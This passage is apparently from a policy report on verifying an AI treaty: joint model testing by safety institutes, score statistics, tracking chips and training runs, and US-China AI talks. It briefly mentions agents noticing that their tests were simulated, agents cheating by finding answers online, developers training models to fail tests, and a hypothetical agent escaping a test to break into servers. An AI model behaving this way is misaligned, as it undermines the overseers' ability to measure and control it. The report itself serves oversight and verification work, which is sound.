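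This freedom creates a risk that evaluators will keep adjusting a prompt until it suits the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Evaluators use two to five questions to see roughly how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They should also record what they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

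Evaluators should start with small runs and keep the full transcripts, along with the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the code and the settings. The host matters because companies may set different limits on the same model or serve a compressed version that performs worse. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades. Someone should also read transcripts, especially from failed or odd runs, to look for broken tasks and for cheating, such as finding the answers online. With these records, the pilot teams could have found Singapore's token problem much sooner.

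The guidance covers only a small part of what a treaty would need. It assumes that evaluators use existing tests, and it doesn't explain how to interpret the results. NAAIMES also excludes uplift studies and tests of agents, safeguards, and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. Those are the tests most likely to reveal that a model could escape control or help an amateur make a virus. The members plan to work on agents next.

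### How far chance can separate two scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model without making any mistakes. Each draws 100 tasks at random from a very large collection on which the model's true success rate is 50%. One institute may happen to draw slightly easier tasks, so their scores will rarely be identical.

The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* and *n* independent tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. In 95% of cases the difference will be no more than 1.96 times that figure, or about 14 points, so one institute could report 57% and the other 43% without either having made a mistake.

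More tasks narrow the range, but slowly:

| Tasks per institute | Difference that chance alone can produce (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 28 points |
| 40 | 22 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 4,800 | 2 points |

The Network advises institutes to keep about a quarter of their questions for the final score. For a 40-task set like Cybench, that would be about 10 tasks. To score a model on 1,000 tasks, an institute would need a set of about 4,000. NAAIMES treats this split as a rule of thumb, so an institute with a very large set could use a smaller proportion for practice. Somebody would still have to write thousands of good tasks, which is feasible for school maths but very expensive for virology.

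The Canadian paper gives a similar example for a single test. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, there may be no good statistical reason to call it better.

Using the same tasks at both institutes would remove the variation that comes from task selection, but results could still differ because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the hacking exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks and the other on 39. Repeating each task reduces the uncertainty, which in that exercise fell over about the first five attempts and then levelled off.

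Using the same tasks also changes what the score means. NIST AI 800-3, NIST's guidance on statistics, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second matters for a treaty, because the concern is what a model knows about viruses in general, for example, rather than whether it can answer 100 particular questions about them. A developer that knew the questions could also train the model to fail them.

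The institutes could keep a large secret collection of test tasks. They could all use some of the same tasks to check their methods, and each draw others separately to estimate the model's general ability. NIST is already moving towards private tests. In July 2026 it launched a platform that grades models on data outsiders don't have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

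### Testing against a treaty threshold

A treaty might ban any model that can complete more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model whose true rate is 45% would comply, but on a test of 100 tasks it would still score above 50% about one time in seven, and its developer could face a false accusation. With 1,000 tasks, the model would score above 50% less than once in 1,000 tests.

The parties might worry more about missing a violation. To catch a model at the 50% limit about 97.5% of the time, they would have to investigate every score of 40% or more on a 100-task test, or about 47% or more on a 1,000-task test. With the smaller test, they would investigate many more models that comply with the limit. The treaty would therefore have to specify the number of tasks and the margin for error as well as the limit, or the parties would argue about them after the first result near the limit.

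Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem of elicitation. If one institute's instructions raise a model's score by about 9 points, as the American ones did in 2024, the gap between the institutes' scores will remain however many tasks they use. With 1,000 tasks each, the gap would be too large to blame on chance, and each side might well accuse the other of cheating. A government that wanted its own company's model to pass could also tell its institute to use basic instructions and report the result honestly.

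In the pilot, the three teams found out why their maths scores differed by showing one another their code and transcripts. A treaty could require institutes to share these, which would help resolve honest disagreements. It could also require them to test the same known model at regular intervals, much as chemical weapons laboratories take proficiency tests. An institute with unusually low scores would then have to explain them before anyone relied on its verdict in a dispute.

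None of the three joint exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control, which are central to many treaty-based plans, and better statistics would do little to fix that. The members chose easier subjects partly because they were learning how to work together, and hacking, which they did test, is relevant. But agreement on school maths or online fraud is weak evidence that they would agree on whether a model could help design a pathogen, because those tests are harder to build and some of the questions are secret.

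A few agents in the 2025 exercise recognised that their surroundings were simulated, which makes their results less reliable.

Even a perfectly run test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers get a model to break into a simulated network, and it has not cheated, they know it has that ability. If it fails, more skilled testers might still succeed a week later. Testers can therefore prove that a model is over a capability limit much more easily than prove that it is under one. A treaty could deal with this by setting a minimum testing effort, such as a number of expert hours and a token budget, and by requiring new tests whenever better methods appear. A developer would then comply if its model stayed below the limit under those conditions, which two institutes could check.

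## Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Two institutes using an agreed procedure could both find that a model is below a treaty's limit and still not know whether the developer had kept a stronger model for itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives other reasons why testing AI products is not enough. A developer could privately use a model for cyberattacks or unsafe research without outside testers ever coming across it. Some rules, such as compute limits, concern how a developer made a model, and a tester cannot reliably work out from the model's answers how many operations the training took.

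Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four checks:

- The developer really did the work it declared, with the code and data it declared.
- The resulting model has the properties the treaty requires.
- The chips in known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a hidden collection of smaller ones, big enough for a violation.

AI safety institutes specialise in checking a model's properties. But a state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so excellent model tests would add little if nobody was searching for hidden data centres.

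### What an inspector has to count

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation), and the length of the run. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is well below 100%. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

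| Training run | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 69 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 690,000 |

(MIRI's draft treaty assumes that chips deliver the full 10^15 in training, which would shorten both runs to about 12 days.)

Inspectors can count chips and look up their top speed. It is harder to find out how long the chips were used for training, because inspectors need to know what the chips were doing on days when nobody visited. If inspectors can't measure utilisation, they can assume 100%, but then a data centre will seem able to do two and a half times as much training as it really can.

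A declared data centre with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8% of them, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 0.1%. To rule out the smaller run, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the year's chip-hours.

Even an honest declaration can differ from the number of operations the chips perform. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. (Aaron Scher is also the lead author of MIRI's draft.) In their example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations are legitimate, but a verifier who accepted a gap of that size could miss five separate runs of 10^24 FLOP.

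### Why a lower limit means more sites

A lower limit also makes smaller buildings relevant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how hard it is to find facilities of different sizes. The table combines its figures with the arithmetic above.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Data centres of this size or larger | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
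|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9½ months | 335 to 1,325 | Large and unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Between the figures above and below | Similar to a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 79 years | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary air conditioning; the facility fits in a 12-metre container |

The counts are estimates from 2023 and cover all data centres, most of which do no AI work. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a verifier could concentrate on perhaps a thousand large sites, but a limit of 10^24 would also require it to look for data centres small enough to fit in a shipping container.

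Satellite images are a good way to find large data centres. One program for recognising data centres in these images found every site above 10 MW in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state making a serious effort at concealment could hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 chips, divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would use about 6 MW, too little to stand out. Even if splitting the run added 30% to the cost, a determined government could afford it. A treaty that exempted every site with fewer than 10,000 chips would therefore miss the whole run.

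### Finding the chips

Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these places could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre.

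Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the large data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Divided into clusters of 1,000, a million chips could complete a thousand training runs of 10^24 FLOP every month.

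Inspection is the simplest way to keep track of chips after that. A country declares its data centres and lists the chips in each. Inspectors visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras to make sure nobody adds or removes chips. They could also watch everything that goes through the gates, as inspectors did under the START nuclear arms treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings to reduce the inspectors' work. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

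Servers could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and measuring how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on each chip keeping its key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

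### Finding out what the chips did

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer keeps a log with the code, the data and regular copies of the partly trained model. The verifier picks segments of the run at random, reruns each one from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

Rerunning a random sample of the logged segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole training run. If 5% of the segments were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But sampling only tests what is in the log. To catch a run that the developer left out, the verifier must also check that the declared work used nearly all the available chip-hours.

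The reruns would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, because the log contains the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the machines, so that it can trust the results, while the developer's side controls everything that leaves the building. The United States and China would also each need to be confident that nobody had tampered with the chips on their way to the data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

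Other methods avoid looking at the code. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to correct the model, while a model that answers written questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and restricting the traffic between groups. Each group could still serve customers but would exchange data with the others too slowly to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the network equipment and leave cameras to watch it.

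This restriction works much better with a high compute limit. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 chips alone would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. The restriction would also block permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video. Researchers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

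Sensors are another option, because training and everyday use draw power in different patterns. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise its work at an affordable cost. They would make this harder by letting inspectors read the code once, while recording the chips' power use and other activity during approved work. The inspectors would then need to see code again only if the readings changed.

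Baker and colleagues also consider devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Each side would need to examine these devices closely, since they could be used to spy or to sabotage a data centre. For precise results, a verifier might need a device for every chip, which means making and installing millions. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

A stronger version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would put a small security processor next to an AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the developer's log, or block unauthorised work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips.

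AI chips could do much of this checking. Many already have security features that let them sign a record of which program they ran, and Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations. These features give the most direct view of a chip's work, but engineers designed them for commercial customers. In 2024, researchers found 55 flaws in comparable security technology from Intel and AMD. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current generation of AI chips or the next could withstand attacks by a government that had them in its own buildings. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has five times that many chips.

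### People who might know

A large training run needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose letting verifiers meet such employees regularly and in person, because a government could cut off a hotline. The employees could confidentially check their employer's declarations against what they knew. Verifiers could also interview employees who had not come forward and look for contradictions between their accounts.

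Financial rewards would also encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe an American scheme that gives people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' funds, and three whistleblowers later received a total of $83 million. A treaty could offer similar rewards, although an employee in an authoritarian state would also need a safe way out of the country.

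It is difficult to say how well this would work. A government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. The group could shrink further as AI models take over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Intelligence agencies can study satellite images, intercept communications and recruit informants without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these national agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries can seldom examine the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller parties to a treaty might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong interest in exposing the other's violations.

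### How ready the methods are

Both surveys conclude that verification is possible but most of the technology still needs work. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance: chip security features, devices that copy data, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The development times in the table are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024.

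| Method | Access the verifier needs | Time to develop | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and guarding exits | Entry to data centres | Under 1 year to count; under 2 for continuous monitoring | Chips that report their location |
| Location signals from chips | Secure chips with an internet connection | 2–4 years | Inspection |
| Repeating samples of training | The developer's logs, in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years | Inspectors who read the code |
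| Limiting traffic between groups of chips | Entry, but no code | Under 1 year | Repeating samples of training |
| Sensors with reference readings | Entry, and the code for a short time | Under 2 years | Inspectors who read the code |
| FlexHEGs | Entry to fit them; designs that both sides have examined | 2–5 years | Inspectors who read the code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Regular contact with staff | Little preparation; results uncertain | Intelligence |
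| Satellite images | None | Under 1 year | Tracking chips from the factory |

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because giving inspectors access can often replace technology. If governments needed a treaty before anyone had built a trusted data centre, inspectors could read the code on the developer's premises. To protect secrets, they might have to live there with restricted communication home. The crudest substitute is switching off the chips, which a verifier can confirm from the power supply. Both methods would work now, but few governments would accept them except in an emergency.

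They also warn that they designed these methods for a world without superintelligent AI. A team of very capable models might find flaws in chips or invent new ways to make chips. Better AI could also help the verifier, but replacing faulty hardware takes years, so an attacker might stay ahead for a long time.

### The state of the work in 2026

Progress since the surveys has been uneven. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty most needs were the least developed. Physical inspection and power monitoring are ready to use, and companies already keep billing records that show how many chip-hours each customer bought. Secure counters on chips and reliable proof of training still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries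 may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the supply harder to control.

Researchers are still looking for easier designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, because this involves watching far fewer connections than monitoring inside the building. The method would provide evidence for checking a developer's declarations, but it does not address hidden data centres.

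Location rules are closest to becoming law, through a bill in the US Congress called the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China rather than verify a treaty. In mid-November, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would allow chips' locations to be checked through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

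A treaty verifier would need stricter rules than those in the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026) notes that inspections are optional and only "periodic" in the version that a House committee passed in March (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post). An owner that knows when inspectors will come can move the chips first. The text that Rehman quotes also covers only chips abroad, so other governments would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States, which a treaty would also have to cover.

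Research on hardware methods receives little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million that a philanthropic group expected to give for hardware methods in 2025. Even the higher total is less than a fifth of what UK AISI receives in a year.

The UK is spending public money on subjects close to verification. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for research on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. Some of this research concerns links between software guarantees and physical devices, which might be useful for verification. The UK government's AI hardware plan supports chips with fewer security flaws, mainly so that British companies can sell more technology. Records from these chips would be easier to trust, but somebody would still have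 to design the verification system.

UK AISI took part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, to test a model in a protected part of the hardware. This meant UK AISI could keep its questions private and Anthropic could protect its model. A treaty verifier would want the same arrangement, but with hardware that could resist an attack by a government.

### What the Network could contribute

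The Network's three joint exercises, eight points of agreement and 2026 guidance all concern tests of what models can do or how they behave. None of them covers how to count chips, inspect a data centre or check a training log. The 2024 mission statement is broad enough that members could start research on these subjects without a new agreement.

The institutes have some of the skills needed to develop these checks. Baker and colleagues say the research mainly needs experts in computer security, along with people who understand AI software and chips. UK AISI already employs people who look for weaknesses in AI systems, and they could try to defeat a proposed monitoring device before any government relied on it. Baker and colleagues name AI safety institutes as possible funders and partners for pilots, and suggest that NIST could run a contest to break the designs. The Commerce Department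 did not include this work in the tasks it gave the American centre in 2025.

The joint tests are also useful experience for checking training runs. When the American, British and Singaporean teams got different maths scores, they traced the cause to their software and settings. A verifier who repeats part of a training run faces a similar problem. Different chips and software can produce slightly different results, so the verifier has to decide whether a mismatch is ordinary variation or a sign of cheating. Institutes could practise this at little cost on a small model with a public training log, without asking any company for secrets.

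Inspecting data centres would be a bigger change, because counting chips and sealing doors is closer to nuclear inspection than to testing chatbots. Inspectors would also need a right of entry, which the Network's founding documents do not provide.

National laws offer little help so far. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. A 2023 American executive order required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 chips of the kind in the worked example, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and its source code, but it would need other evidence to find a data centre that a developer had not mentioned.

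The governments behind the Network have much more power over chips than their institutes do. Two of the three makers of high-speed memory are South Korean and the other is American, while ASML is in the EU. These governments already restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them. If they used the same controls to record where each new chip went, they could build much of a chip register without China's help. They would still need Taiwan, which is not a member of the Network, and the register would not include the chips that China makes for itself.

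### When dangerous models need less compute

Compute limits are becoming weaker, and some people would conclude that governments should rely more on testing what models can do. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. In the worked example, the violator would then need 1,000 chips instead of 100,000.

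Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, since a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give a model more computing time when people use it. An inspector who counted only the operations in the original training run would miss these gains. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced work and give society time to prepare before the same abilities become widely available.

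Capability tests avoid some of these difficulties because they measure the danger more directly. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can help an amateur make a virus, it doesn't matter much that the developer obeyed a limit of 10^24. Regular tests of models just below the limit would show the parties when to lower it. The institutes could run these tests well and could start with open models.

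Capability tests cannot replace the search for hidden training. As training requires fewer chips, a violator can more easily train a dangerous model in a building that looks like a warehouse, and nobody will bring that model to an institute. This trend therefore makes capability tests more necessary, but it also makes the most dangerous model more likely to escape them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying ways to slow the trend, such as the research restrictions in MIRI's draft. A chip register would also be more valuable if governments set it up now, while a dangerous training run still needs many chips and few factories can make them.

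Checking a declared model still requires some hardware evidence, because the developer might submit one version for testing and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tested and deployed versions on protected hardware, then checking that their code and weights match. The Network's members could avoid this problem in their joint tests of open models, since every institute could download the same weights. With a closed model, a treaty partner would have to trust the developer's claim that the versions match until such hardware was secure enough to rely on.

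## China's absence and other routes to shared testing

The Network's ten members trust one another far more than the parties to an AI treaty would. Six of the nine members besides the United States are its military allies, though members have quarrelled, most recently over British access to American models. Verification is most useful between governments that don't trust each other, and the two governments that matter most in AI are the United States and China. Each regards the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

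China's models are also close competitors to American ones. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. The points work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model slightly more than 55% of the time. These votes are a poor guide to skill at hacking or biology, where the gap may be wider. Still, a treaty without China would restrain American developers while a close competitor continued, and the United States would probably not stay in it for long.

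Better tests would not make up for China's absence from the Network. Chinese officials have little reason to accept the results when the United States and its partners test an American model, and the Network's testers have no access to China's closed models.

When the Network launched in November 2024, China had not named an official national institute, although several government-linked bodies did similar work, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out. A member that wanted to invite China would first have had to decide which body to approach.

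### China's counterpart

A candidate emerged three months later, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which is more accurate. Tsinghua University lists eight founders: Tsinghua itself, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies that study the information industry, CAICT and CCID.

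CnAISDA claims to represent China in dialogue with AI security researchers abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. But it launched with no director, and its website listed ten experts but not their roles. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the American and Chinese agencies that deal with advanced AI.

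CnAISDA therefore resembles the Network more than it resembles UK AISI. If Singapore invited it to a joint test, someone would still have to choose a Chinese laboratory to run the models. The candidates would include institutions outside CnAISDA, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is headed by the well-known safety researcher Zeng Yi and was not among CnAISDA's founders.

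Chinese testers would at least recognise most of the subjects. In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and includes a system for grading risks. Two months earlier, the Shanghai laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI had published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

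Legal power lies with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which clears generative AI services for use and requires security assessments from the developers of large language models. On paper, it can demand more than any American agency can. But its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, so foreign governments may doubt that its assessors care as much about loss of control as about politically unwelcome answers.

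The Asia Society calls this separation an "expertise-authority gap" and finds the same gap in Washington, where the American testing centre knows most about testing models but cannot stop a release. Two testing bodies could agree on a method and still be unable to make their own governments use it.

The two sides have barely talked so far. CnAISDA's members had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. When the Asia Society wrote, American officials, including those from the testing centre, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at summits that both attended. Scientists have made more progress, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who backed CnAISDA, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI.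 However, neither can negotiate for China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society says this was because diplomats and White House officials ran them without the backing of an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

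China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the Beijing summit in May 2026, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement. Interest grew after CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Huxiu suggests, based on the dates, that this near miss led to the agreement that followed, but neither government has made the connection.

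On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a dialogue on AI in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Neither man runs an agency that tests models, and because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute could disrupt it.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. The governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

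The two presidents described their aims differently. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

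Bessent came closest to describing the work of the safety institutes. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the US and Chinese governments to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they make sure people stay in charge. The Network already shares methods in this way, but such sharing would not give either government access to the other's models, and Bessent did not promise that access.

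Chinese commentators have suggested a fuller agenda. Yuyuan Tantian expected officials to discuss a common scale for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a bigger role for other countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The reporting rules would cover which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, and what happens if it doesn't. In November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). A shared list of duties would give verifiers something to check, but neither government has adopted Abiri's proposal.

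Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and repeated his call for human control. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing on testing, verification or a session of the AI dialogue. Five days after the meeting, Caixin still described the dialogue's next round as scheduled for November, so it is unclear whether officials held it.

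The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its basic rules are unsettled. Officials have not said publicly who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also have to agree on who decides whether an incident is serious. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a Chinese company's servers. If the United States alone decides what to report, it can classify the break-in as minor and not report it.

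Alerts are self-reports, so the channel cannot verify a treaty. But American and Chinese intelligence agencies will sometimes learn of incidents in the other country on their own. Each government could then compare what it knew with what the other reported, and after several years it would have some evidence of how honest those reports were.

### Could China take part in joint tests?

The Network's narrow remit should make it easier for China to take part. Its members no longer present their work mainly as a response to risk, and they have not tried to agree on how much risk is acceptable. A Chinese laboratory that joined a test would have to accept a procedure for scoring answers, but not ten other governments' views on censorship or on who should build powerful AI.

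Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, makes a commercial version of this argument. If each country requires its own tests, a company selling in both must pay for two sets. He suggests that international standards bodies and research organisations make some of the methods compatible, starting with less political subjects such as watermarks, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and safety testing. He would combine this cooperation with red lines around military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure and advanced chip design.

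A treaty would need more than Zhang's list provides. Watermarks have little to do with superintelligence, and the red line around infrastructure attacks might exclude the hacking tests the Network has the most experience with. The United States and China could spend years making the easy tests compatible and still have no agreed way to measure a dangerous ability.

Export controls are a more immediate obstacle. In 2025 the American government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founders, on its Entity List, which restricts what American organisations may supply to the academy. The American testing centre could probably discuss published methods with the academy's researchers, but it would need legal advice before sending them software or unpublished test material. The June order against Anthropic also showed that the American government can use export controls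 to deny foreigners all access to a model.

The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The talks were probably easier to start without chips on the agenda, but a treaty that limits training compute would have to include chips. The AI dialogue could lead to shared tests without bringing the two countries any closer to counting each other's chips.

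Testing also requires access, and requests for access arouse suspicion. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a system's safety properly without using it. According to the Asia Society, this can sound in Washington like an attempt to obtain American technology. The suspicion has grown since 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Transcripts from a joint test of a closed model would also contain such answers, though in much smaller amounts.

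Some tests are dangerous to share. Since April 2024, the American nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. They could not show a Chinese team the questions without revealing which steps in making a weapon they consider hard. The Asia Society nevertheless thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants knowledge of how to make biological or nuclear weapons to spread, whereas each accuses the other of cyberattacks.

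A joint test could also reveal who is ahead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, Chinese officials may reasonably conclude that they should reveal less. The leading side also has a reason to be careful, because China might spend more on its own models if a test showed that an unreleased American model was two years ahead. Public leaderboards already reveal much of the gap between released models, so this objection mainly concerns unreleased ones.

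Most of these problems are much smaller with open models. All three of the Network's joint exercises used them, and American and Chinese testers could do the same. They could choose one open model from each country, agree on the tasks, each run both models on their own computers, and exchange scores and transcripts. Neither side would have to send chips, secret models or restricted software across a border. Any lead the test revealed would be one that a competent laboratory could measure for itself.

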